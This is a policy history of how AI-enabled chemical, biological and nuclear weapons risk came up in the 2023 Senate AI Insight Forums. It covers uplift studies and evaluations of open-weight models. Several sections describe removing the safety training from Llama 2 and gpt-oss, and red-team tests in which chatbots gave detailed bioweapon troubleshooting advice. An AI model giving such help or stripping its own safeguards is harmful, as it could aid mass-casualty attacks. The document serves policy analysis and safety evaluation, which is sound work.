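# Chemical, Biological and Nuclear Weapons Risk in the Senate AI Insight Forums, the 2024 Senate AI Roadmap and the House AI Task Force Report

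## How the Forums and Reports Came About

In the autumn of 2023, four US senators hosted nine private meetings on artificial intelligence, called the AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, ran them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The same four senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, and a bipartisan House task force published a report that December. The meetings and the two documents covered AI policy as a whole, from copyright to jobs. One recurring worry was that AI could help someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction.

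Officials group these weapons under the initials CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons, such as nerve gas, poison people. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or the toxins that living things produce. A radiological weapon (a "dirty bomb") scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while a nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atoms. Biology took up most of the discussion, partly because know-how is a larger part of the barrier to making biological weapons. Microbes multiply by themselves, whereas a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and guarded and which advice can't supply.

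### Chatbots, biological design tools and uplift

A chatbot could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon by explaining a method or suggesting why an experiment failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2023 that some steps in producing a bioweapon involve knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks (*Oversight of A.I*, printed 2024). He worried that AI could "empower a much larger set of actors to misuse biology".

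Biological design tools, unlike chatbots, are specialised models that design or predict biological molecules and sequences. Researchers use them to develop drugs, but they might also help someone design a harmful agent that doesn't exist in nature. Roughly, chatbots affect how many people could make a known weapon, while design tools affect how bad a weapon a skilled person could make. The two risks are easy to confuse. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, the text for the doomsday forum, asked whether AI could help people "more easily create a deadly novel pathogen". His question covers both risks, since "more easily" mainly concerns chatbots and "novel" mainly concerns design tools.

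For either kind of tool, the useful measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI than with whatever was available before (the baseline). Suppose ten beginners try to bake sourdough bread with a cookbook and a search engine, and six get an edible loaf. Ten similar beginners also have a chatbot, and seven succeed. The baseline is six in ten and the uplift is one in ten. (The numbers are invented, and with groups this small the difference could easily be luck.) Someone who watched only the second group might credit the chatbot with all seven loaves. An experienced baker might get no uplift. So a chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question shows little about uplift until someone checks how far the same person would have got without it.

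### Why Schumer added forums to hearings

Schumer announced the forums in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose transcript CSIS (2023) dates to 21 June 2023. The speech set out a framework and a process. Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, called innovation the "north star" of AI policy and attached four conditions to it, whose initials make up the name:

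- **Security**, for the country against adversaries and rogue groups, and for workers against the loss of their jobs.
- **Accountability**, for example for companies that exploit users or take other people's intellectual property.
- **Foundations**, meaning democracy and above all elections.
- **Explainability**, so that users can learn why a system gave a particular answer.

This was a set of headings for later legislation, without bill text. The only mention of weapons was the phrase "a new age of weaponry", in a list of dangers. But Schumer's ten proposed forum topics already included "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

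In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then has five minutes for questions, often on unrelated subjects. Schumer argued for a new process because Congress would not reach good policy that way before the technology changed again, and because it had little past legislation on AI to build on, unlike on health care or defence. The four hosts, writing in the roadmap as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, also justified the new process on the grounds that AI does not fall neatly under any single committee. Schumer said the committees must still remain the "key drivers" of the response and keep holding hearings.

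In the summer of 2023, the AI Working Group held three briefings for senators with academics and with defence and other government officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The group described the last as the first classified briefing for all senators devoted only to AI. The nine forums followed between 13 September and 6 December. The hosts reported more than 150 participating experts, while Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests.

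### How the forums ran

The hosts invited all 100 senators and kept the public out (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, Associated Press). Reporters could enter the first forum only at the start, and Grisales (2023), in *Top tech CEOs discuss future of AI on Capitol Hill*, described for NPR a long table of panellists facing rows of seats for senators. Each speaker had three minutes on a subject of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Associated Press). The other senators were there to listen, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Axios (2023) that they sat there and asked no questions.

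Later forums were shorter and drew far fewer senators. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record of all nine forums on the website Tech Policy Press, counts more than sixty-five senators at the first. At the eighth, the doomsday forum, it lists only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla besides the hosts. Many staff attended, however. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that about eighty congressional staffers were taking notes. The fourth forum had sixteen participants and lasted two hours, and some of them told Miller they had felt rushed.

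Participants also wrote statements, which could be up to five pages long and were due before the event (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Schumer's office put the statements online afterwards.

### The dispute over secrecy

Objections began before the first forum. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that assesses national AI policies, wrote to Schumer about the closed briefings. The letter, quoted by VentureBeat, argued that if senators had identified risks in AI systems, they should record and publish that information. This is probably the strongest objection where weapons are concerned, because the public can't judge whether a proposed safeguard fits the evidence without seeing it.

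Warren told the Washington Examiner, in *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress could do it in public, and that the Senate already had a suitable format in hearings, where witnesses sometimes take an oath and senators ask hard questions. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". After the forums ended, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had taken part in the second one, condemned the "year-long, closed-door process" behind the roadmap in comments that Tech Policy Press published.

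The AI Working Group wrote that it wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge one another, and the hosts chose this format for that reason. Capps thought it had worked, and told Lazzaro that nobody in the room wanted a partisan moment for television. Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz both told the Washington Examiner that they saw no harm in hearing from executives this way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who later attended the second forum, told VentureBeat that people speak more directly when they aren't tied to public talking points, but that nobody is then accountable for what they say.

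Schumer had told reporters that some later forums could be open, as Axios and Grisales both noted. In the event all nine were private.

### What the public can know about the forums

There is no public transcript of the forums. The available sources, each with its own weakness, are the written statements, Schumer's opening and closing texts, and what participants chose to tell reporters.

The statements are the strongest evidence because their authors signed them, but they were written before the meeting, so they can't record replies, concessions or changes of mind. For example, Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, writes that one of his central points in the room was that the playbook of the last fifty years won't do for the general AI systems now on the way. That line is in the introduction he added for publication, not in the statement he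 gave the senators. The set is also incomplete. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists fifteen participants, while Miller names seventeen, including Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and Huey-Meei Chang, a China specialist at Georgetown University, who are missing from the office's list.

Schumer's office released several of his remarks "as prepared for delivery", including *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*. These texts show what he planned to raise, which is not always what he raised. According to Miller, Schumer opened the doomsday forum by asking each participant for a probability of catastrophe, but the published opening text does not include that question.

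Participants' accounts are the only source for the discussion itself, including the first forum's exchange over biological weapons and Meta's Llama 2 model, and they are incomplete. Many speakers repeated their own remarks to reporters outside the room, but a person who described what others had said at the first forum spoke to Jalonick and O'Brien only anonymously, citing the forum's rules.

An ordinary hearing leaves a much fuller public record than the forums did. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, testified under oath at the July 2023 hearing and attended the doomsday forum in December. Anyone can read the senators' questions and the researchers' answers from July, but the only public records from December are their written statements and a few remarks to the press.

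### Timeline

- **21 June 2023:** Schumer presents the SAFE Innovation framework and announces the forums.
- **25 July 2023:** A Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds a public hearing on AI regulation, with biological attack as a main theme.
- **13 September 2023:** The first forum brings together 22 participants, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI, which includes tasks on CBRN risks and which President Trump revokes in January 2025.
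- **6 December 2023:** The eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios, and the ninth, on national security, close the series.
- **April 2024:** Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, publish a separate plan for extreme AI risks.
- **15 May 2024:** The AI Working Group publishes its 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*.
- **December 2024:** The House task force publishes its report.

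### What a roadmap or a task force report can do

Neither document is legally binding. To make law, both chambers of Congress must pass the same bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The AI Working Group was not a committee, so it could not send a bill to the Senate floor as a committee can. Its roadmap is advice to colleagues, in which the four senators "encourage" committees to consider a law or "support" an idea. The House task force was in the same position. Its report also left little time to pass bills, because it came out only weeks before the 118th Congress ended in early January 2025, and bills that have not passed when a Congress ends lapse.

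Congress usually has to pass a second law to fund a programme. The first, an authorising law, sets up the programme or allows it to continue, and often states how much Congress may spend on it. The second, an appropriation, lets an agency draw funds from the Treasury, normally for one year at a time. Congress can authorise a programme and then appropriate less than the authorised amount, or nothing.

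The roadmap asked Congress for both legal authority and funding. The AI Working Group wanted Congress to authorise the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, by passing the CREATE AI Act, and then to fund it separately. The group also requested money for parts of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act that were "not yet fully funded". Those programmes had been authorised but still lacked full funding two years later. The roadmap's best-known figure, at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, was a target that the four senators urged the Appropriations Committee to meet, as they could not spend the money themselves. Much of what they proposed on CBRN threats also required funding and so depended on the same committee.

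## How Weapons Came Up in Eight of the Nine Forums

Biological weapons came up at the first forum, on 13 September 2023, in a short exchange between two guests. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, said his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2, a Meta language model, in a few hours for $800. He said the altered model then gave instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

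Llama 2 is an open-weight model. Meta put its trained parameters online in July 2023, so people could download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. OpenAI keeps the models behind ChatGPT on servers it controls, where it can watch for misuse and cut a user off. Senators had already worried about Meta's models, but mostly about smaller harms. After an earlier Llama model leaked, they sent Zuckerberg a June letter, available on the U.S. Senate's website (2023), and the first harms they named were spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment.

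### Three accounts of the exchange

The Washington Post reported the exchange, citing two people familiar with the meeting who spoke anonymously because it was closed. The Press Herald reprinted the story. Meta declined to comment. Harris gave the Post a statement complaining that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'". There is little doubt that some such clash took place, since the page for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) advertises an account of what it felt like to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

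Two senators who attended, and one other person familiar with the forum, later gave reporters a fuller account. They said Harris's engineers got the answer after some prompting, and they did not mention anyone removing safeguards. They also said that Zuckerberg pointed to YouTube, and that Harris replied that YouTube had no such guides and Llama 2 would be more detailed anyway. One senator remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that got the room's attention. But nobody probed further, and the forum moved on to the next speaker.

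Politico published a third version in March 2024, describing the exchange as a win for Zuckerberg. According to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, a summary of Politico's story, Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search and the audience laughed. This summary deserves less weight than the other two accounts because it is second-hand, partly machine-written, and calls the forum a hearing.

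The disagreement over prompting matters more than the one over laughter. If prompting was enough, Meta's safeguards had failed in the model as released, and a closed model might have failed in the same way. If Harris's team had to alter the model first, the problem is specific to open-weight models. The $800 figure suggests that the team did alter it. None of the accounts mentions a biologist checking whether the instructions would have worked.

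### Whether safeguards on open-weight models hold

Harris claimed that people can undo the safeguards on an open-weight model and that the resulting model would help someone make a weapon. The first claim has held up well. In *BadLlama*, published weeks after the forum, Gade, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and colleagues undid the safety training of a mid-sized Llama 2 model for less than $200, a quarter of what Harris said his team had spent. The model kept its general abilities.

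In his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) listed the protections Meta relied on. Meta chose its training data, had experts try to draw harmful output from the model (red-teaming), trained it further to behave well, and worked with cloud companies that add their own filters. Those filters don't apply to a copy of the model on someone's own computer. Red-teaming finds faults but can't stop a later user from putting them back. Zuckerberg wrote that the filtered systems are the ones "most people will actually use". That is probably right, but Harris was worried about the few people who would deliberately avoid them.

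Choosing the training data looks more durable, because it is harder to add knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then trying to train the knowledge back in. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which is a serious gap once a model can search the web. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, a co-author of the paper, had spoken at the second forum.

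### Whether the output gave real uplift

Harris's second claim is much harder to judge because his demonstration had no comparison group. A proper test might compare three groups of beginners, all with internet access. The first would have nothing else, the second would also have Llama 2 as Meta released it, and the third would have the altered version instead. If the third group does no better than the first, the altered model adds nothing and Zuckerberg is right. If it does better, the gap between the second and third groups shows how much help the safeguards had blocked.

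The choice of what to measure also matters. Having experts grade a written plan is cheap and safe, but a plan that reads well may fail in a laboratory, where practical skill counts and beginners can't tell a wrong instruction from a right one. Researchers can better test how beginners would do in a laboratory by watching them carry out harmless procedures that need the same skills.

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (October 2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger, Justen and colleagues described a test closer to Harris's demonstration. Hackathon participants posed as attackers seeking a pandemic virus and put openly malicious questions to an ordinary and an altered version of Llama 2. The ordinary version mostly refused, but the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information for obtaining the virus. This supports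 Harris's point about safeguards, but the study doesn't test Zuckerberg's point because it had no group using only a search engine.

Zuckerberg had a good case in 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told the Senate in July that current AI tools filled in the missing steps of bioweapons production only "incompletely and unreliably". Llama 2 was weaker than the best closed models, so its instructions were probably flawed, and whatever was correct in them may well have been public. Zuckerberg gave further reasons for open release in his prepared text. More people can inspect an open model and fix its faults, small firms can build on it, and the next leading open model was coming from Abu Dhabi, so restraint by Meta would not have kept such models off the internet. He added that Meta would reconsider if systems got close to superintelligence. Fortune (2023) observed that the executives' recommendations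 at the forum largely matched their companies' interests, and Zuckerberg's certainly matched Meta's.

Harris's argument is stronger when applied to future models. A model can gather scattered facts in one place and answer follow-up questions, which a web page can't do, so it may add something even if each fact is already online. A company also can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his statement for the ninth forum, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt estimated that cheaper, often open models trailed the frontier by eighteen months to two years. In July Amodei had thought AI might supply all the missing pieces within two to three years. Together, the two estimates would put that ability in freely downloadable models by about 2027 or 2028. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months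 behind the frontier.

Zuckerberg was probably closer to the truth about Llama 2's uplift, but Harris was right that Meta could not enforce its safeguards after releasing the model.

### How developers test open-weight models now

Meta later ran the kind of comparison that was missing from the 2023 exchange. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its researchers gave teams of two people six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. The teams had either no relevant training or a moderate amount, and all of them could use the internet, but only some could also use Llama 3. Experts graded the plans, and the teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better. This was a reasonable test of planning, but the teams did not have to show that their plans would work.

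OpenAI went further in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues acted as the attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. This is the right version to test, since a determined user will remove the safeguards in the released copy. Even so, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level for biology. Wallace and colleagues judged that it might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

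That last comparison has a weakness. If each new open model is only a little better than the previous one, and developers compare only those two, no single release looks dangerous even as the improvements add up. A comparison with an internet-only group avoids this problem, but it costs far more and takes longer.

Rival developers also test one another's models. Amodei said on the ChinaTalk podcast in February 2025 that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, had done worse than any other on a safety test Anthropic ran. The test checked whether a model would give out bioweapons information that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Harris and Zuckerberg had disagreed on roughly this point. Amodei did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet. He gave few details, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with DeepSeek's.

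Meta has since moved partly towards its critics' position. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it will not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic biological or chemical attack, unless it can first reduce the risk. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, still listed problems particular to open-weight models, including that their safeguards can be removed and that they cannot be recalled once released.

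### Max Tegmark and the autumn forums

None of the nine forums' official titles mentions weapons. Even the session that Schumer had first described as "guarding against doomsday scenarios" became "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in the Senate AI Working Group's published list. Miller compiled a list of the issues discussed at every later forum except the third, on the workforce, and "nuclear and bioweapons" appears only under the eighth. Weapons were clearly not a main subject at any of the other forums, though someone may have made a passing remark that no one reported.

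The second forum, on 24 October, was about innovation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attended as president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, does not mention chemical or biological weapons. He mentions nuclear war once, when quoting a statement signed by AI executives and researchers that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His longest nuclear example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. He argues that weak oversight led to the accident and that the backlash then stopped new American reactors for over thirty years.

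Tegmark's concern was loss of control. He divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, general systems that people can control, and systems so far beyond human ability that people can't. He wanted no licences granted for the third kind until developers could prove the systems safe. He treated the first two largely as sources of benefit, with biochemistry as one of his examples of progress. Biological design tools are narrow systems, and he would have required licences for narrow systems only in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. A drug-discovery model that could also design toxins might therefore not need a licence, depending on how a regulator interpreted "high-risk".

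Tegmark wanted independent auditors to examine highly capable general models before deployment, including the risk of publishing their weights, which he called "an irreversible act". Regulators could then limit publication as a condition of the licence. The developer would carry the burden of proof, so in an argument like the one in September over Llama 2, Zuckerberg would have had to show that the model gave no dangerous uplift. Instead, it fell to Harris to show that it did. Tegmark set no capability level at which the rule would begin, so it is unclear whether it would have covered Llama 2.

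Other guests at the second forum also discussed open-source models, both as a national security concern and as a chance for American firms. The subject came up again at the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, on 8 November. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, which supports the Firefox browser, told Miller he had expected people to present open models as a security threat and was surprised that they mostly didn't. He accepted that future AI might pose security risks but called it a "red herring" to attach them to open source, arguing that outside scrutiny makes software more robust. His argument is good for accidental flaws, which outsiders can find and repair, but weaker for deliberate misuse, because a user who wants the safeguards gone will not install the repaired version. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought it more useful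 to ask how to release an open model responsibly.

Zuckerberg's point also came up as a legal question in the sixth forum. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability for what other people post on them. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that generative AI should have similar protection because it draws on other people's material, much like a search engine. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project disagreed because a model composes new text, and Tegmark had asked Congress to write that view into law. Nobody seems to have applied this debate to weapons. If Arnold and Tegmark are right, a developer whose model helped with an attack could not claim Section 230 protection on the grounds that the facts were already online. It would still be unclear who is responsible if somebody else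 had altered the model. Jain said most people in the room wanted liability to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, which in Harris's example could be either Meta or the person who removed the safeguards.

Weapons of mass destruction don't appear in Miller's lists for the forums on high-impact uses, elections, and transparency and copyright, or in Miller's account of the workforce forum. The argument about open models resumed in December, when the investor Martin Casado defended open source at the doomsday forum, and both the roadmap and the House report addressed it again in 2024.

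### The national security forum

The last forum met on the afternoon of 6 December, a few hours after the doomsday forum. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 participants, many of them from defence and technology companies such as Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. The list also includes Charles McMillan, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

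Schumer had planned a discussion of military adoption of AI and competition with China. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) asked how the Pentagon could buy the best AI and how startups could sell to it. He warned that adversaries might get ahead, but did not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) lists three points of agreement: American leadership in AI helps national security, keeping that lead requires more money, and only China can compete.

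McMillan's statement, *AI an Essential National Security Asset* (2023), has the most to do with nuclear weapons. He described AI mainly as a tool for maintaining the weapons that the United States already has. It could search monitoring data for early signs of problems in the stockpile, catch faults in the manufacture of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, and speed up the simulations that predict how weapons perform. He briefly mentioned chemical and biological threats, which the national laboratories already help the Department of Homeland Security assess, and suggested that AI might predict how epidemics spread. He didn't discuss whether AI could help anyone make such weapons.

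McMillan also had a more speculative idea about deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Cold War theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn worked from two-player games, which suited a world with two superpowers. Now several nuclear powers have to watch one another at once, with incomplete information. AI programs had recently beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, where players also have incomplete information, and McMillan wondered whether similar programs could help rethink deterrence. He said he was unsure it would work, but thought rivals might try it anyway.

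McMillan also wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and its laboratories to lead in applying AI to national security. He asked for new money so that AI work would not draw on funds for modernising the stockpile. The laboratories have since become more ambitious. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the present American defence programme can't by itself protect the country against AI-enabled threats, and they propose immediate steps to adapt the NNSA laboratories. A fact sheet from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) sets out a plan to build frontier-class models with the laboratory's own data, including results from weapons tests. McMillan had noted that such data would be highly classified and separate from commercial AI. This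 separation is also a safeguard, because a commercial chatbot can't reveal test results it has never had access to. A model trained on those results would need much the same protection as the data.

Schmidt wrote about the spread of powerful models without naming any chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. He called cheap, powerful models "a large-scale proliferation problem", thought a sophisticated attacker could easily remove their guardrails, and expected versions open to misuse to circulate on the dark web. Harris had made a similar argument at the September forum, which Schmidt also attended. Schmidt proposed that developers stop and consider how to handle a model once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities, but he didn't specify which ones. He also warned that some safety tests are too dangerous to publish. This is a problem for biology, where a detailed list of test questions could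 show an attacker what to look for.

The other former officials did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Allen, who had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon, wrote about computing infrastructure, procurement rules and careers in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*. *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023) mentions nuclear power, but only as an example of an earlier transformative technology. Portman, a former Republican senator from Ohio, opposed a single regulator for all algorithms and wanted anyone proposing new powers to show first where existing ones fall short. He did allow that the most advanced systems might need new structures to manage novel risks. AI-assisted weapons would be an obvious example of such a risk.

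### AI in nuclear command

AI could help someone outside the nuclear states build a bomb, or a nuclear state could put AI into the system that controls its existing weapons. The first risk depends on knowledge and materials, and getting enriched uranium or plutonium remains the main obstacle. The second involves nuclear command, the network of sensors, communications and people through which a president learns of an attack and orders a response. The danger is a false alarm, or a leader with too little time to question the AI's output. Testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge doesn't reduce this second risk, because the government decides what to connect to its weapons.

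Neither version got much attention at the ninth forum. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, came closest. In 2019, while running the centre, he said publicly that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before adding AI. Shanahan (2023) does not repeat this in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, but he warns that mutual suspicion could push the United States and China to rush untested military AI into service, risking uncontrolled escalation, and recommends talks between them. According to Miller, Matthew Biggs, who heads a union of federal engineers and technical workers, told the forum that humans should be involved in every national security decision. Schmidt thought governments could probably agree on meaningful human control over robotic warfare, though he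 was writing about drones.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who came to at least part of the forum, had already introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. The act would have barred federal spending on autonomous weapons systems that launch nuclear weapons, or pick or engage targets for them, without meaningful human control. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but a later administration could change that policy without Congress. The bill did not get out of committee and lapsed when that Congress ended.

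Congress did put weaker language into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The act makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The policy also covers checks that an order is genuine, which the Markey and Lieu spending ban did not mention. But the act does not back the policy with a ban on funding, as the bill would have. A month earlier, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

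These texts deal mainly with who gives and carries out the launch order, and less with how a president comes to believe that an attack is under way. The 2022 review's commitment to keep a human in the loop also covers actions critical to informing the president's decision. The spending ban in the Markey and Lieu bill would still have allowed a president to order a launch based on an AI system's false report of incoming missiles, because a human would have made the decision.

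## Biological Weapons Evidence at the December Doomsday Forum

Seventeen participants met for the eighth forum on the morning of 6 December 2023. Schumer planned an hour on the long-term risks of AI and an hour on solutions. He wanted to discuss risks such as the deadly new pathogen in his opening text in "concrete and sober terms". He also asked the guests to drop the usual comparisons with nuclear power and bioweapons, since he thought most uses of AI were less dangerous than either.

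Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, submitted the most detailed evidence on weapons. His firm had spent most of the year testing chatbots for the companies that make them. The attendee list from Senator Schumer's office also includes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness at OpenAI.

### Gryphon's tests of chatbots

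In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told the senators that Anthropic had originally approached Gryphon to red-team its models, and that Gryphon had been working with developers since February. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that the Anthropic work took more than 150 hours. Casagrande's testers had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and long experience in biosecurity.

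They wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that usually hold an attacker back, from choosing an agent to carrying out the attack. The best models gave useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage. An experienced scientist could learn about the parts of an attack that no scientific training covers, while someone with less training could get help with choosing and obtaining an agent and troubleshooting laboratory work. One of Gryphon's staff, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studies a pandemic-capable virus, found the troubleshooting advice on that virus to be at postdoctoral level.

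A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the testers asked every question at least ten times. The models got almost all the questions right at least sometimes, and some of the critical ones nearly always. "At least sometimes" is a low bar, because a model that answers a question correctly one time in ten has about a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries. A beginner also might not know which answer to trust.

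Gryphon and the developers also tested versions of the models that simulated how they would have performed several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. The test used more than a dozen questions, "asked 10,000 times", though it is unclear whether that was the count for each question or for all of them together. Repeating questions this often makes small changes visible. If a model gets a question right half the time, an estimate of that rate from ten tries will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 tries by half a point.

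Casagrande wrote that a year earlier, Gryphon would probably have judged the risk low because the models didn't understand scientific concepts, and that a year later, models that could "truly aid misuse" might already be on the market. He gave no scores and named no models, since the statement was a summary of what he could share publicly. Outsiders therefore can't check how steep the improvement was, and one year of improvement doesn't show how long it will continue.

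However, a moderate gain in reliability could turn a chatbot from a hindrance into real help. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an unaided beginner fails if the model's advice on any of them is wrong. If the advice is right 80% of the time at each step, the project succeeds about 11% of the time. At 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, and in real projects people can notice a mistake and try again.

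Gryphon also ran workshops for Anthropic with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who listed the kinds of misuse most important to prevent and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. Besides weapons aimed at people, the list included damage to ecosystems, attacks on the biotechnology economy, disruption of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and the reconstruction of details that editors had removed from sensitive papers. Anthropic wanted the list so it could train its models not to help with any of these. Casagrande was also building tests that developers could run repeatedly on new models.

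Casagrande acknowledged that none of this evidence measured how much more AI helps than a search engine or a library, or showed that the knowledge alone would enable an attack. He called the lack of large comparisons a "major shortcoming" of the work so far. Another participant, Alexander Titus, also asked for baselines.

### The RAND study before and after publication

Casagrande could cite only one comparison, a study on which Gryphon had collaborated with the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Teams planned a biological attack on paper, some using the internet alone and others also using a chatbot. He said that the teams with a chatbot planned the operational side "significantly better" and that the scientific side showed no significant difference. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams.

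RAND's interim report, whose abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, had left the operational impact to future research, and Semafor was still waiting for the final results in mid-November. RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* announced them on 25 January 2024, seven weeks after the forum, so the senators could not have looked them up.

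The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), describes a study whose core was twelve teams of three people, divided among four scenarios with different attackers and aims. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and one also had a different chatbot, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, then scored each team's plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

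RAND's main measure was viability, the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores. It multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a plan with an 8 and a 2 gets a 4 and not a 5. This makes sense because an attack with brilliant logistics and hopeless biology still fails. The average scores were:

| | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
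| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

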